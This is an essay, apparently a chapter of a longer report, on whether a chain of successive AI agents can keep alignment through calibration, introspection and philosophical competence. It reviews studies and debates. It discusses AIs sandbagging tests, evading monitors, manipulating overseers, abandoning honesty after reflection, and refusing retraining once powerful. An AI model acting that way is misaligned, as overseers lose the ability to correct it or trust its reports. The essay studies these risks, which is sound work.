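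Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether experience helps models judge their own abilities. They offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even, while one that accepted only the tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and still roughly broke even. All the models remained overconfident, even after failing half the time.

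The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. In a separate experiment on longer software tasks, every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend when they asked about half-finished work: estimates fell over time for 97% of Claude's tasks. But they fell almost equally for successes and failures, so the growing doubt was no more useful than the growing overconfidence.

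### When the right response is to decline

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged if the model declines. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% without a full answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, despite its lower accuracy. Its published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, so it was much better at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly.

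Some questions have no answer because information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, with the models they were trained from. Reasoning training made the models more accurate but worse at declining to answer such questions, even in maths and science, the subjects they had trained on. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar drop in this ability in seven reasoning models, which wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

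The usual reward in this training helps explain the result. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that rewarding only correctness gives a model an incentive to guess when it is uncertain. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.05, while declining to answer gets zero.

### Can a model observe its own thinking?

A model can talk fluently about its thoughts because its training data are full of people describing theirs, so its reports are weak evidence of what is happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by changing the model's internal activity directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produces in a Claude model, subtracted the average pattern for other words, and added the result to the model's activity during an unrelated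 conversation. Lindsey told the model that a thought might be injected this way and asked whether it noticed one.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected thought about 20% of the time. It did so before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own output. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released Claude models reported an injected thought. Injecting thoughts also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

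Some of the failures were strange. After Lindsey injected the thought "ocean", the model said it noticed nothing and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it was aware of the injected thought.

In another test, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong. Opus 4.1 said this was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the activity pattern for bread beforehand, the model said the word was intentional. This suggests that the model consults its earlier internal activity when it judges what it meant to say. It also shows that the model can sincerely misreport its intentions if something has interfered with that activity.

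These results are good evidence that a model's reports about itself can depend on what is happening inside it. Informed oversight needs much more than noticing a single artificial thought one time in five. It needs reliable explanations of, for example, why A[1] left a clinical trial out of its report. Lindsey also warns that the models may invent details in their accounts, such as how a thought felt.

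Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports. In the Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or hand it to a teammate whose earlier results it had seen, and the aim was to get as many right answers as possible between them. A model that knows its limits should hand over the questions it would get wrong, which Ackerman could identify from an earlier test. Most models did this to some extent. But after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the length and subject of the question, the correlation between handing over a question and getting it wrong in the earlier test was never above 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

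Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model that ever did better with a teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone. It did so on two sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points. Several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at these. Others tended not to delegate even to a teammate that had answered everything correctly. OpenAI's models almost always answered too many questions themselves, which suggests that training can make a model delegate too little even when it has some ability to recognise that it needs help.

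*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of this research, describes an ongoing debate about whether models have metacognition or only imitate it. A perfect imitation would be enough for a chain of agents, but a model that has only learned how people sound when they are unsure seems most likely to fail in situations that no person has described.

### Do these skills improve with capability?

The evidence is mixed on whether self-knowledge improves with capability, so developers can't rely on each agent in the chain to have more of it than the last. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence on single coding tasks fell steadily as Claude models became more capable, but they found no such trend in GPT or Llama models. Reasoning models predicted their success on longer tasks no better than other models did, and sometimes worse. Ackerman found that newer models generally did better in the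 Delegate Game. In Lindsey's main test, the two most capable models did best, but performance was not strongly related to capability among the others.

Training seems to matter at least as much. None of the models Lindsey tested before their final stages of training could tell injections from ordinary trials better than chance. The best net score on the Artificial Analysis benchmark has also risen quickly, from 33 around the time of GPT-5.5 to 44 in September 2026. It is now 54, even though the company has since removed the easiest questions. Part of this rise comes from greater factual knowledge, but Carbon's result shows that a model can also lead by declining more of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

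### The case for wise machines

Johnson and colleagues argue that developers should aim for metacognition directly. They think wisdom consists of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve, for example because values conflict or the situation is unlike anything in the available data. Some strategies, such as "trust your own judgement" or "trust the experts", deal with the problem itself. Metacognitive strategies are for deciding which of these to use, what further information to look for, and when a result is so implausible that something must have gone wrong. Daphne had good reasons both to trust herself and to trust her colleague, and her wisdom was in choosing between them.

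Ordinary training may not teach a model the limits of its own judgement, because it usually rewards the output and not the reasoning behind it. An answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest first training models to recognise when a situation calls for a particular strategy, such as intellectual humility, and then training them to apply it. Developers could also reward a model for explaining its choice of strategy well. Johnson and colleagues also suggest aligning AI with good ways of reasoning instead of with the "right" values, since people disagree about values and may come to reject the ones they hold today.

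No experiment shows that this proposal works. Wisdom is also hard to measure. A good test needs a realistic situation and has to score the reasoning as well as the outcome. Johnson and colleagues suggest that human raters could score a model's reflections on social dilemmas, but a model trained on such scores might just learn to sound humble. They accept that no test can replace experience of how a system behaves in the world, so they want people to introduce wise AI slowly. They also ask how people would know if an AI became wiser than they are, but leave the question open.

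They hope that wise AI would care more about the common good because people with good metacognition tend to, but that is weak evidence about a machine that acquired the skill in a different way. Good metacognition could also help a scheming agent. As Barkan and colleagues point out, a model that wants to score below its true ability on a test has to know which questions it could answer, and overconfidence would make it miss its target. A model that tries to evade its monitors also has to predict whether it will succeed, because a failed attempt may expose it. Better self-knowledge makes a corrigible agent safer but also makes a scheming one more dangerous, so it can't replace the other properties that the chain has to preserve.

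### Building the competence in small steps

Calibration is the easiest part to train, as long as somebody can find out whether the answers are right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty for badly chosen confidence to the usual reward for a correct answer. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the model's stated confidence. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where the squared term is called the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

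p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which is higher for answers more likely to be right, so the model still has a reason to be accurate. The method substantially improved calibration without much loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence that a model expresses in its reasoning.

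The reward does less to correct the fault in A[7], which was 97% confident on unfamiliar cases where it was right 70% of the time. On such cases it would earn about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.49 if it stated 70% confidence. But if only one training question in a thousand is like this, correcting the fault raises the average reward by less than 0.0001. Developers can strengthen the incentive by setting aside whole types of task and testing the agent's confidence on those. This should help the agent notice unfamiliar questions, but developers can only set aside types of task they have already thought of.

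Developers can train an agent to stop or ask in a similar way. They can remove a necessary fact from a question and reward the agent for noticing, or penalize it for failed attempts, as in the contract experiment. True reports of reasoning are harder to reward because people rarely know an agent's real reasons. Injected thoughts are an exception, since the experimenter knows what the right report is. But an agent trained on them might get better at noticing injections without getting better at explaining its ordinary decisions.

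When nobody knows the answer to a question, a later agent may supply the missing signal by answering it. Khaitan and colleagues could score the model on open conjectures because software can check a proof once somebody finds one. In a chain, A[8] might answer questions that A[7] couldn't, and developers could then check A[7]'s confidence against those answers. They would be training later agents on questions at the edge of what earlier agents could do, where confidence matters most.

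This works only if the later answers are right. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models from different companies to predict whether software tasks would succeed, all three made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. If A[8] shares a mistake with A[7], scoring A[7] against A[8]'s answers will reward A[7] for being confident in that mistake.

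Some questions may never have a checkable answer, such as whether a formal definition of corrigibility captures what people want. Developers can test how accurate an agent's confidence is on similar questions that do have one, but they have to assume that it is as accurate on the questions that don't. Even if it is, asking for help may not be enough. If A[7] correctly reports that it is only 60% confident in the definition, its overseers may have no better estimate. In that case, the agents must either stop or build A[8] on a definition with a 40% chance of being wrong.

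## Competence in philosophy and in judging it

Whether a formal definition of corrigibility captures what people want is a philosophical question that no experiment or calculation will settle. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call questions like this "conceptual". Nobody has access to the true answer and there is no widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering arguments. Whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory is a conceptual question, while whether a chemical causes cancer isn't. Many questions are only partly conceptual. For example, mathematicians can prove that no voting system has all the properties on some list, but they can't prove which of those properties a fair system should have.

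Premise 5, that small steps can reach every competence the plan needs, is hardest to defend for philosophical questions. An agent can show it has learned chess by winning, but it's less clear how it could show it has learned to judge what its successor should want.

### What Zhu and Dai meant by competence

In 2018 Zhu suggested that MIRI's mathematical research was really an attempt to specify "metaphilosophical competence". In *My take on agent foundations* he listed some questions he hoped it would make exact, such as whether an agent will get stuck in false beliefs and whether it will avoid catastrophes.

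Wei Dai found Zhu's use of the term "metaphilosophical competence" confusing because he thought Zhu was applying it to a combination of rationality and philosophical competence. Dai uses "philosophical competence" to mean being good at philosophy, and "metaphilosophical competence" to mean being good at working out how philosophy should be done, for example well enough to teach it to an AI. He distinguishes both from rationality, which is more like forming accurate beliefs and acting sensibly on them.

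Zhu agreed that he had combined them, but he suspected that enough of any one of the three would bring the other two. Metaphilosophy is a kind of philosophy, so a good enough philosopher should be good at it too. He admitted that it was less obvious why a rational agent should be good at philosophy, but he argued that philosophy resembles a science with very poor data, namely people's intuitions about what their concepts should mean. A theory is good if it is simple and fits most of these intuitions. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much wellbeing they produce, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules, each fit many moral intuitions but get some wrong. Zhu thinks philosophers disagree mostly because they are confused, and that a sufficiently rational AI would not be confused.

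Dai found this plausible but wasn't convinced by the arguments for it. Somebody might discover a procedure for doing philosophy without being able to carry it out efficiently. A robot with a philosophy module connected only to a loudspeaker could explain what rationality is without changing how the rest of the robot behaves. People also start with different intuitions, and being rational doesn't obviously give anyone good ones. Dai thinks disagreement persists because philosophy has no foundations that everyone accepts, so anyone can challenge a theory by challenging its assumptions.

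If Zhu is right, training agents on mathematics, forecasting and other subjects with checkable answers should also give them philosophical skill. But if Dai is right, A[7] could pass every test in those subjects and still be a bad judge of what A[8] should value.

### Errors that never end

Zhu's main example was the criterion behind logical induction, that no trading program can profit without limit from a reasoner's probabilities. He thinks this is exactly what it means for a reasoner not to be stuck in error forever. Suppose a reasoner always gives a probability of 90% to a certain type of claim, but only half of these claims turn out to be true. A program that sells shares in them at 90 cents will make an average of 40 cents on each one for as long as the mistake continues. Conversely, if a program can exploit some pattern forever, the reasoner never corrects it. So to ask whether any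 way of reasoning, including a neural network's, avoids permanent error, people could ask whether it satisfies the criterion. Zhu hoped that results like this would help to guarantee that distilled agents stay aligned.

One commenter replied that the main benefit of the research was helping developers understand what good reasoning is before they tried to build it, not providing formal guarantees. Dai answered that even if MIRI solved every open problem on its agenda, it still couldn't build a philosophically competent AI.

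The details of the criterion support Dai here. A program makes money from a mistake when somebody proves or refutes the claim. If nobody ever does, as with the claim that it is wrong to eat animals, the program can't collect, and a reasoner could be wrong about the claim forever without violating the criterion. The criterion also allows any finite number of mistakes, so a chain of a dozen agents could make many without violating it.

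### The argument from weak feedback

The disagreement about terms leads to an argument against premise 5:

1. An agent with great power has to settle philosophical questions about values, about its own goals and about arguments nobody has seen before.
2. Philosophy gives slow and disputed feedback.
3. An overseer therefore can't reliably tell progress in philosophy from persuasive error.
4. Small, checked steps therefore may not lead to an agent that is good at philosophy.

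There are reasonable replies to all four claims.

### Can the questions wait?

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that a powerful agent would need philosophy to apply concepts such as harm and honesty to unfamiliar cases. People learn these concepts from familiar cases and use philosophy to handle the distribution shift when they meet new ones. For example, an agent that must not harm anyone might be able to copy a person's mind, and it would have to decide whether deleting the copy is harm. There may be no objectively correct answer, but people may still care that the AI extends the concept as they would, and not in another way that fits the familiar cases equally well. Carlsmith therefore calls for "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy.

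Defenders of the plan can reply that most of these questions can wait. Christiano's plan leaves them to people, who would have corrigible AI systems to help them think. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, doubted in an exchange with Dai that preventing the most serious misalignment would require solving many new philosophical problems. He thought of decision theory and game theory mostly as capabilities, and said people could postpone the question of which beings matter morally. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes another researcher's view that the first aligned AI will quickly make it possible to run human minds as software, and that those minds can then work on the philosophy.

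Carlsmith also thinks people often exaggerate how much philosophy alignment needs. People regularly get philosophical questions wrong, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich or whether a remark was dishonest, without disastrous results. An AI doesn't need a subtle theory to know that people don't want it to kill everyone or lie about its motives, and when it is unsure it can often ask. Carlsmith would first build AIs that don't go rogue, then use them to work on problems that need a more exact understanding of people, such as how to govern the settlement of space.

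Dai told Leike that even a short list of problems could be serious. AIs or people will soon argue persuasively that AIs deserve rights, and the public probably won't accept that the question has to wait. People may also have to make important commitments and bargains before they understand the decision theory behind them. In another discussion, Dai pointed out that if a group uses AI to lock in its current values, there may be no later chance to correct them, whereas societies can probably recover from bad economic policies.

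Carlsmith's example of a question that can't wait is what counts as manipulation. Even the AIs that help people with alignment research will probably be able to manipulate them. Suppose A[7] is writing an accurate report on A[8]. A[7] knows that its overseers will approve A[8] if the report starts with the tests A[8] passed and reject it if the report starts with the ones it failed. A[7] has to start with something, so it can't avoid influencing the decision. It needs to know which kinds of influence are acceptable, including in cases its overseers don't understand.

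This is a serious problem for postponement, because the people who return to the postponed questions will rely on AI advisers. Still, an agent's concept of manipulation doesn't necessarily need to be perfect. Carlsmith thinks an AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty could still be honest in all the cases that matter. But he expects difficult cases to require a closer match to human concepts, and manipulation by something much smarter than its overseers is a difficult case. So people can probably postpone most, but not all, of philosophy.

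### Slow and disputed feedback

Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) compares philosophy to a computer that can keep changing its answer. The computer eventually gets the right answer, but nobody can tell whether its current answer is the final one. Somebody can always reopen a philosophical debate with a new argument, whereas a mathematician can end a debate with a proof. People have worked on some philosophical problems for thousands of years without a final solution.

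Other subjects also involve claims that nobody can check yet, but they often have good substitutes for a direct check. Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 today, but people can look at how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. Developers can test an argument for an AI's safety on a deployment where little can go wrong. Carlsmith points out that ethics has no such substitute. People can observe that moral opinion has changed, and even converged, but they can't tell from this whether it converged on the truth.

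Some philosophers think this contrast is exaggerated. Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers of varying ability rather than through visionary leaps. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) concludes that if he is right, AIs that can automate the sciences can also automate philosophy, with many copies working on small problems in parallel. That would strongly support premise 5. But the post also says that Dai is more likely to be right, and one respondent asks why philosophy lags so far behind if it is just another science. Researchers have imperfect formal accounts of how science and mathematics work, but nothing remotely similar for philosophy.

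In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis agrees that this is the main obstacle to automating philosophy and tries to remove it. Ruthenis defines philosophical reasoning as finding new ontologies, meaning sets of concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately. A good ontology is compact, predicts accurately and works for new examples. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. That explanation fails by Ruthenis's definition because chemists had to give phlogiston positive weight to explain why some materials lost weight when they burned, and negative weight to explain why metals gained it.

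If this definition is right, an overseer could test some of the philosophy that a chain needs. For example, it could check whether a new theory of how networks come to have goals correctly predicts the behaviour of networks that weren't used to develop it. The definition is less useful for deciding what an agent should value, since an experiment can't show that a moral theory made a false prediction.

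In another reply, someone who had started a company told Dai that philosophers should look for feedback in practice, because people are terrible at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The founder claimed to have learned more about decision-making, and even about personal values, from building things and failing than from reading and thinking. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever answered this way. The founder replied that people normally learn through contact with reality, and that the exceptions need defending. This is good advice for thinking more clearly, but it doesn't identify an experiment that would settle a disputed question in ethics.

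The founder also suspected that there might be no correct way to do philosophy. Another reader saw this as a reason to worry more. Smarter agents might find a correct method by themselves if one exists, but otherwise people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they delegate the work.

### Telling progress from persuasion

Leike accepts much of the claim that overseers will struggle to judge philosophy. He told Dai he was less optimistic about AI helping with philosophy than with technical research, because philosophy is often much harder to evaluate and may be no easier to evaluate than to produce. He could easily picture an AI writing a charismatic, persuasive manifesto that was very hard to refute, but thought this would be much harder to do with false claims about mathematics or data.

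Dai asked what would happen if developers trained AIs on easier kinds of reasoning first and worked up to philosophy. The training could work, fail visibly, or appear to work while people accepted persuasive but wrong arguments. Even a visible failure would be bad if it came late, because people would then have AIs at or above human level in everything except philosophy. Dai suggested training AIs on every kind of reasoning in parallel, so that developers would notice early if philosophy lagged. He acknowledged that this wouldn't help if the training only appeared to work.

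One critic of Dai's position argued that people wouldn't knowingly give power to philosophically incompetent AIs, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. This is reasonable if the incompetence is obvious, as it is when another mathematician can point to the error in a bad proof. But the only flaw in a bad moral argument may be a premise that some people reject.

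Cooper and colleagues think that people can judge philosophical arguments much better than philosophical conclusions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amount of happiness is infinite. If Alice has said she means only finite cases, people on both sides can see that Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant, even if they don't know whether utilitarianism is true. An overseer could therefore evaluate A[8]'s reasoning without knowing the right answer.

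This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can evaluate philosophy. As evidence, Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers on both sides of a debate often agree about which arguments are important, although few of the big debates have ever been settled. But this also shows the limits of the approach, because philosophers have long agreed about the quality of many arguments without reaching the same conclusions.

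### Measuring philosophical judgement

To test models' judgement, Cooper and colleagues collected short texts that defend a position, along with critiques of each text. Experts then rated every critique from 0 to 1. One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

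One critique is that this argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 rated the first critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. That critique sounds like a standard objection, and the model accepted it without checking it carefully.

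Models have improved since then. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests into a score on which random guessing gets 0:

| What the test measures | Share of the index | Estimated best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Judging arguments as the experts do | 60% | 85 |
| Giving consistent probabilities and preferences | 20% | 100 |
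| Answering questions about decision theory | 20% | 100 |

Noise in the experts' own ratings limits the best possible score on the first test to about 85, so the highest realistic score on the index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues expect models to start approaching the limit of the first test in about a year.

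This is some evidence for Zhu's view that philosophical skill comes with general ability. The 2025 study also found that generally more capable models did better, although letting a model reason before it answered usually didn't help. The decision theory test supports Leike, who expected AIs to learn decision theory along with other capabilities. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the test's 407 questions correctly. But experts can confirm the answers to these questions. The index leaves out another 130 questions, which are about models' attitudes in decision theory.

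The tests provide less evidence about whether a chain could go beyond human philosophy. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score for judging arguments is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A perfect score means a model judges arguments just as these experts do, so a later agent that noticed a mistake they had all missed would lose points. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the 1,461 arguments, though agreement was high when others rated the same ones. Consistency doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but someone completely committed to a terrible moral theory can be perfectly consistent.

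Models may also do well for the wrong reasons. In the 2025 dataset, model-written critiques were more likely to be weak, so a model could have gained points by recognising their style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training a model on the experts' ratings to improve its judgement. The trained model agreed with the experts more often on new critiques, and it kept its advantage when the researchers had the critiques rewritten, so it hadn't only learned to recognise style. But most of the improvement came from spotting low-quality critiques, while an overseer in the chain would have to spot high-quality ones that are wrong.

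In another experiment, language models proposed definitions of concepts, looked for counterexamples and repaired the definitions. A model judged the counterexamples and accepted about twice as many as human experts did. More rounds of repair made the definitions longer but no more accurate. The procedure was close to what premise 5 requires in philosophy, a series of small improvements with a check on each, and it quickly stopped working. However, the experiment tested only one simple procedure, and a better judge might have helped.

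### A ladder of philosophers

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes applying the induction to philosophy. Human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not the philosophers share their conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train better AIs, which would grade the next ones. The proposal relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, many readers could tell that Derek Parfit was an outstanding philosopher, but very few could have written his books.

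Even if this is true of people, it has to stay true as the agents improve. Suppose philosophers at level 100 can recognise good work up to level 110. AIs at level 110 can then grade work up to some higher level. If every agent can judge work 10 levels above its own, this process has no limit. If each agent can judge only 90% as far ahead as the previous one, the gains are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, and the agents never get past level 200. If the figure is 50%, they never get past 120. A gradual decline in the ability to recognise better work could therefore be enough to limit progress, even if the ability never disappeared abruptly at some level, which Bentham's Bulldog would find a bit surprising.

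The ladder also assumes that judging arguments is the main thing a philosopher has to learn. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: coming up with ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to past ideas. He thinks AIs might learn to evaluate ideas fairly well from examples. The other two parts are harder, because there are few examples of people having new philosophical ideas, and nobody can observe how a philosopher's way of thinking changes. Dai doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it would be safe to train a good judge and then search for the arguments it rates most highly.

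Suppose a judge rates arguments from 1 to 10. It gives sound arguments at most 9, but it gives a 10 to one bad argument in a thousand. If an agent submits ten bad arguments along with some sound ones, there is only about a 1% chance that a bad one is rated highest. If it submits 10,000 bad arguments, about ten of them will get a 10, so the highest-rated argument will almost certainly be bad. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but submitting more arguments makes the agent much more likely to find one of the judge's mistakes.

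Bentham's Bulldog worries more that the ladder could lead in several directions. Perhaps the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian are equally good philosophers, and better reasoning will never make them agree. Overseers could train several lines of AIs to find out, and trust them where they agree. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post had similarly suggested building better and better models of philosophy, comparing them with one another and with careful human reasoning, and choosing actions that are acceptable under most of them. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody would know to test because it hasn't been discovered yet. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the models learned philosophy from the same books.

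Bentham's Bulldog considers a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would train many AIs with different rules of reasoning, such as how much weight to give to intuition or simplicity. They would find out which rules work best on questions with checkable answers, then use those rules for philosophy. This has the advantage of using real feedback. But two sets of rules could work equally well in physics and forecasting and still give different answers about whether insect suffering matters. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reaching the right answer in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and estimates about a 60% chance that AIs could in principle discover the answers to important moral questions.

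### How much philosophy the handover needs

Arnold's claim about "technical philosophy", from a 2025 post about Anthropic, is mainly about the developers. He means the ability to define abstract concepts so precisely that the definitions still hold if an AI pushes them to extremes or comes to understand the world very differently from the people who wrote them. He thinks AI companies may have to stop for a decade or more to develop this ability, because some research requires one person to think deeply for a long time. An Anthropic employee, speaking for himself, asked whether an AI with an IQ of 150 couldn't help align one with an IQ of 155, and so on, until an AI was powerful enough to stop others from building reckless ones. Arnold thought this was a fairly reasonable point but was still quite worried.

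Greenblatt estimated about a 5% chance that alignment requires a pause of 10 to 30 years. Like Clymer, he thinks people only need to develop one AI that they can trust even on problems they can't check, and can then leave the remaining work to it.

His plan for getting there has two parts. Developers would first rule out gross misalignment such as scheming, which could make every later test misleading. They would study models with such faults, including some they had deliberately trained that way, to find out which countermeasures work. They would then test how the AI behaves on difficult, open-ended tasks. Some of these could be philosophical problems that people have already spent years on, so the testers would know more about them than they could learn during the test. Developers would also measure how well good behaviour carries over from easy tasks to medium and then hard ones.

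Arnold replied that this assumes what is in dispute. He thinks developers need philosophical competence to produce the trustworthy AI in the first place. They have to judge whether a countermeasure has removed the scheming or only changed it into a form their tests don't detect. They also have to know whether their experiments on easy and hard tasks address the right question.

The disagreement matters because Greenblatt expects developers to find a working method by testing promising combinations of measures, and he guesses that they would need to try no more than about 32. Suppose exactly one of the 32 works, and it always passes the tests. If 10% of the others also pass, a combination that passes has only a 24% chance of working. If just 1% of the others pass, the chance is 76%. Greenblatt may be right that the search is short, but its success still depends on how good the tests are, and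 Arnold thinks that depends partly on philosophy.

Greenblatt then said that Arnold was conflating two claims. Greenblatt accepts the first, that developers will have to think carefully about concepts and can't rely on experiments alone. He doubts the second, that they will need extreme philosophical competence, perhaps from decades of difficult work. Arnold agreed that he had somewhat conflated them. He considers the first very likely and the second moderately likely, and sees no clear line between them. Both think philosophy would matter much more if people had to align vastly superhuman AIs by themselves. They still disagree about whether careful but ordinary thinking is enough to recognise the first AI that deserves people's trust.

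Greenblatt's position on how much philosophy people must do themselves seems more plausible, because they don't have to solve every problem their successors will face. But it makes it extremely important that people judge correctly whether the first AI is trustworthy on problems they can't check. If they wrongly decide that it is, its skill at philosophy won't help them.

### Whether alignment and philosophy conflict

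Carlsmith thinks advanced AIs will eventually be capable of human-like philosophy, because they will understand how people reason. He thinks the main difficulty will be getting them to reason that way themselves. For example, an AI might start out committed to honesty, decide after reflection that something else matters more, and begin to deceive people.

Dai has argued that the conflict is deeper than this. Nobody has settled what values are or whether morality is objective, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about both. But an AI with that uncertainty can't be sure that it should do what people want. If there is an objective morality and people disagree with it, perhaps the AI should follow morality instead. Corrigibility conflicts with philosophical competence too, because an AI that is much better at philosophy than its overseers will sometimes have to accept corrections that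 it has good reason to think are wrong.

Dai therefore worries that training an AI to be aligned will damage its philosophical reasoning. The AI might come to believe that there is no objective morality because that belief causes the least trouble in training. It might say it is uncertain but never apply that uncertainty to its own values, or it might learn to hide its doubts. Cooper and colleagues (2025) mention a milder version of this worry, that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas.

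One reply to Dai is to divide the work between systems. Some would do philosophical research without acting on it, and others would follow instructions without trying to be good philosophers. This could work well for many tasks, but it is hard to apply to the overseers in a chain. An agent that decides whether its successor has good values has to both reason about values and act on its conclusions.

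Dai's argument shows that a good philosopher can't be completely certain that it should be aligned, but a chain may work without that certainty. A judge can doubt that a law is just and still apply it because she thinks courts work better when judges don't follow their own theories. Similarly, an AI that is unsure about ethics has a good reason to let people correct it, since its own conclusions might be wrong. But this reason gets weaker as the AI becomes a better philosopher than the people correcting it, and the chain is supposed to produce such an AI.

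There is little evidence about the size of this effect, and Dai himself is unsure how much to conclude from the argument. The rising scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index suggest that safety training hasn't stopped models from getting better at judging arguments. But a model can be good at finding flaws in other people's arguments and still be unwilling to question its own goals. To find out whether safety training suppresses this kind of reasoning, developers could compare a model's answers about its own values before and after that training, though they would still have to decide which answers showed better philosophy.

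## Giving an agent power that its overseers cannot take back

Developers can compare a model's answers before and after training only while they can still retrain it. Premise 6 is that what overseers observe during this period will still hold once an agent is powerful enough to refuse retraining.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, think overseers have no good reason to count on this. They make this part of the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in more detail in its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*.

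### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the period before any AI or group of AIs could, if it preferred to, kill everyone or stop people from changing it, and the period after. People can learn from failures only in the first period, because nobody survives a failure in the second. However many experiments people run in the first, they have to apply the results to the second without having tested anything there. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think several superintelligences policing one another would avoid this problem, because that arrangement would also have to work the first time.

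Their example is a man called Bob, whose colleagues are thinking of making him dictator of their country. The colleagues could first make him the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his position. But the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the real job, and he has no army to send to parliament. His good behaviour in the town is therefore weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

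Developers could try to trick an AI into believing that it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for this is less capable than the AI that matters. An AI that has been told about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built a weapon and understands it in detail. With a good enough theory of how AI minds work, developers could predict what an AI would do with a real opportunity, but they would be relying on it in the one case where nobody had tested it. If the AI builds successors, developers would also need a theory of how the successors' minds differ from the ones they studied.

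Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for two centuries, with only a few small anomalies such as a drift in Mercury's orbit. At the Earth's orbital speed, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by less than one part in 100 million. At 90% of the speed of light, it gives less than a third of the correct energy. Physicists who had tested the formula only at low speeds would have had a huge amount of evidence for it, but would still have lost a spacecraft that relied on it near the speed of light.

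The argument shows that overseers have to extrapolate, but their extrapolation may still be right. One critic points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Whether an agent's good behaviour will carry over when it gains power depends on why it behaves well. An agent that is nice only because it is weak will behave differently with more power, while one that never considers whether it could get away with something might not. Overseers would see the same good behaviour from both agents in the first period.

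### A schemer's reasons to wait

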